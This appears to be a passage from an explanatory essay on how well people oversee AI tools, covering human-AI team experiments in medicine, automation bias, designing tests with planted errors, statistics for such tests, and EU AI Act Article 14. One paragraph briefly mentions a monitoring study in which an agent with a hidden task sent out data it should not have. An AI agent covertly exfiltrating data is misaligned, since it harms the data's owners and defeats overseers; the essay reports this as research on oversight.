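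Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at deciding when to trust the software. This is plausible for identifying birds, where a person who knows a species can see that the suggested name is wrong. But as the tool improves, it becomes harder for the person and the tool together to outperform the better of the two alone, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers that the person might wrongly change. Many of today's models are better than the software in those experiments, so more everyday questions may now fall in the last row of the table.

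Results also varied by type of task. Choosing among fixed options gave an average loss of 0.27, while creating something, such as a text or an image, gave an average gain of 0.19. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no reliable effect. Only three experiments divided a task between people and the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and also too uncertain to rely on.

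Trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors a little, but that doctors using it do worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model. The 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases, according to a later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

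Doctors helped by a newer model still wrote treatment plans that scored below those of leading models alone in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The study had 101 American doctors each write plans for six cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. They used conventional references for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and whatever they liked for the rest. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included these suggestions, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI as the doctors had used it.

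Some doctors assigned to use AI never opened it, and those who did exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages per case on average. This was underreliance, which a campaign against automation bias would make worse. Training might help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work in which doctors seemed to benefit more when they had been taught about AI or when AI was part of a shared way of working.

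The opposite problem appears when the advice is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review gives the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong. The other columns are calculated from those shares and the 70 per cent accuracy of the last 40 suggestions.

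| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Final accuracy, tool at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists beat the suggestions, and only by about a percentage point. Experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions much more than it helped them avoid overriding correct ones. If the very experienced radiologists caught errors and overrode correct suggestions at the same rates with a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would be right about 80 per cent of the time, well below the tool. In practice both rates would probably fall.

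A person and a tool together thus seem most likely to outperform either alone when the person is better at the task, or at a part of it identified in advance, and can recognize the cases where she is better. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including even beside a more accurate AI if she prevents rare, very harmful errors. An average score can hide that benefit, so a test has to be designed to find it.

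### A test with planted errors

Everyday records usually can't supply c or f, because nobody knows which accepted answers were wrong. A test needs questions with known answers. The procedure might look like this:

1. Collect answers that the tool has really given, including some of its mistakes, and have experts establish the right answer to each question.
2. Mix the wrong answers among the right ones at roughly the rate users meet in practice.
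3. Randomly assign typical users to answer the questions with the tool or without it.
4. Record each person's final answer, how long she took and how confident she was.
5. Count catches among the wrong answers and wrongful overrides among the right ones, separately for each type of error.
6. Tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong, and let nobody act on the answers in the meantime.

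The tool's own past mistakes make better test material than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The participants should also be real people. When Bean and colleagues used simulated patients instead, the results were much better than those of real people. Comparing the participants' results with those of a group without the tool, and with the tool's original answers, shows whether the person and tool together do better than either alone.

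Researchers can also vary the advice itself to learn how errors affect people's decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared doctors who received erroneous advice with doctors who received error-free advice. The doctors were randomly assigned, which removes the doubt about who took part that affects the results of Shi and colleagues.

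Suppose participants catch 37 of 100 planted errors. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 100) = 0.0946

or roughly 9 points either way. A design that raised the catch rate from 37 to 43 per cent could easily go unnoticed in a test of this size. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the 100 results are independent. They aren't if ten people each see ten of the errors, because a careful person will tend to catch several. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of errors each person sees and r is how similar one person's results are to each other. With m = 10 and a modest r of 0.1, the margin grows from 9 to 13 points. It is therefore better to test more people on fewer errors each.

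Testers also need a large sample to measure wrongful overrides, but here the reason is the low limit. If participants override none of 100 right answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, above the limit of 1.9 per cent in the first example. Participants would have to override none of about 155 right answers before a tester could be reasonably sure that the rate was within the limit.

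The realistic proportion of errors in the second step makes the test longer. If the tool errs once in 20 answers, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 answers, which take almost 17 hours of participants' time at 30 seconds each. Making half of the answers wrong would cut the time to under two hours, but people would soon expect errors and look harder than they do at work. A tester without time for the realistic version can still use the shorter one to measure what people can catch when they are alert.

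Results by type of error are often more useful than the total. In this invented example, a delivery firm tests its drivers on 100 faulty routes. The ranges are calculated with Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the simple formula for small counts.

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong town | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60–86% |
| Missing height limit | 30 | 3 | 10% | 3–26% |
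| Road closed since the last update | 30 | 4 | 13% | 5–30% |
| **All** | **100** | **37** | **37%** | **28–47%** |

The total would mislead the firm, because its drivers are good at noticing a wrong town but poor at noticing a missing height limit, the error that destroys vans. Even with only 30 cases, the table shows that the firm shouldn't rely on drivers to notice that error from the route display. The firm could buy a map with better height data or put the van's height on the dashboard, then test again.

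Omissions need to be measured separately. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on their medical cases and found that more than 80 per cent of potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A doctor who checked every line of the advice for mistakes would still miss these omissions. A tester can delete a necessary step from a good answer and count how often people put it back.

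The recorded times show how much checking time each corrected error takes. If checking adds 20 seconds to every answer, each corrected error in the first example takes 20 / (0.05 × 0.367) = 1,090 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The confidence ratings show whether people know when they have missed an error. In the programming experiment with silent defects, most people who missed a defect were fairly sure that their program was right.

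Scoring mistakes can create a false effect. Shi and colleagues found two such mistakes in their own data before publishing. First, left-over answers from an earlier study had given some unassisted committees about seven members instead of three, which made people without AI look better than they were. Second, a program that read the answers had discarded 25.8 per cent of the unassisted responses to the cultural questions because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08 per cent of those from people answering the smaller questions, whose screen had forced a standard format. This difference had produced most of the benefit that the smaller questions appeared to have there.

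The answer key can also be wrong. In one example, people seemed to have deferred to a model that, according to the key, wrongly called an agent's behaviour suspicious. When the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had sent out data it shouldn't have. The key apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious.

Averages also hide differences between people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Yu and colleagues in which AI help improved some readers' work and worsened others', in ways that were hard to predict. An employer might therefore need to give staff different instructions for the same tool, but it would need many answers from each person to be sure.

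### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that provide information or recommendations for a person's decision, as systems in tool mode do.

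Awareness is a weak requirement because general warnings seem to help little. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the system's accuracy (*a* in the formula), but it sets no minimum for *c* and no maximum for *f*. A provider could therefore supply a clear manual, an override button and a paragraph on automation bias even if no one has measured whether overseers catch errors.

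These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for selecting job applicants or deciding on social benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

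Ordinary navigation and web search are not on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components in the management of road traffic, but a route on a driver's phone is hardly one. A general assistant isn't high-risk merely because somebody asks it about a rash or a bridge. If a company builds the same model into a product for ranking job applicants, Article 14 will normally apply to that product. So the article doesn't help the piano driver, but it should help an official who uses an AI's recommendation to decide on benefits.

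In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system and to blame the front-line worker when it fails. He would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and that the proposed form of oversight works, before seeking approval from the public or its representatives.

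The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex machine fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Naito describes this person as absorbing responsibility without keeping meaningful control. Wu and colleagues describe conditions in medicine that could produce this. Developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably flag uncertain outputs.

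One reply to these criticisms is that catching errors isn't the only reason to have a person decide. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to give reasons, to treat someone with dignity or to slow a process down. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain herself to an official even if the official rarely changes the outcome. This is a fair objection to judging every arrangement by c and f, but it doesn't justify a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent harm from errors.

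Vaccaro and colleagues argue instead that where law or ethics rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare a person using the AI with a person working without it. The person using the AI usually does better. On this view, Green's evidence is a reason not to rely on people to make a bad system safe, but not a reason to withhold a good system from people who must decide anyway.

A third reply is that poor oversight doesn't matter if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that in dangerous fields the number of failures matters, and it can rise while the error rate falls. For example, a 5 per cent error rate over 10,000 decisions produces 500 errors, while a 1 per cent error rate over 100,000 decisions produces 1,000.

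Naito focuses on the reviewers' time. If each item takes L minutes to review properly and V items arrive, the reviewers need V × L minutes, and when they have fewer, they must skip or skim some items. He cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity, when promotion left them less time per application. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by only ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years, so he would limit how much material enters review. His model is theoretical and covers fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more work. A hospital whose scans come from its own patients may be able to hire enough readers to keep up.
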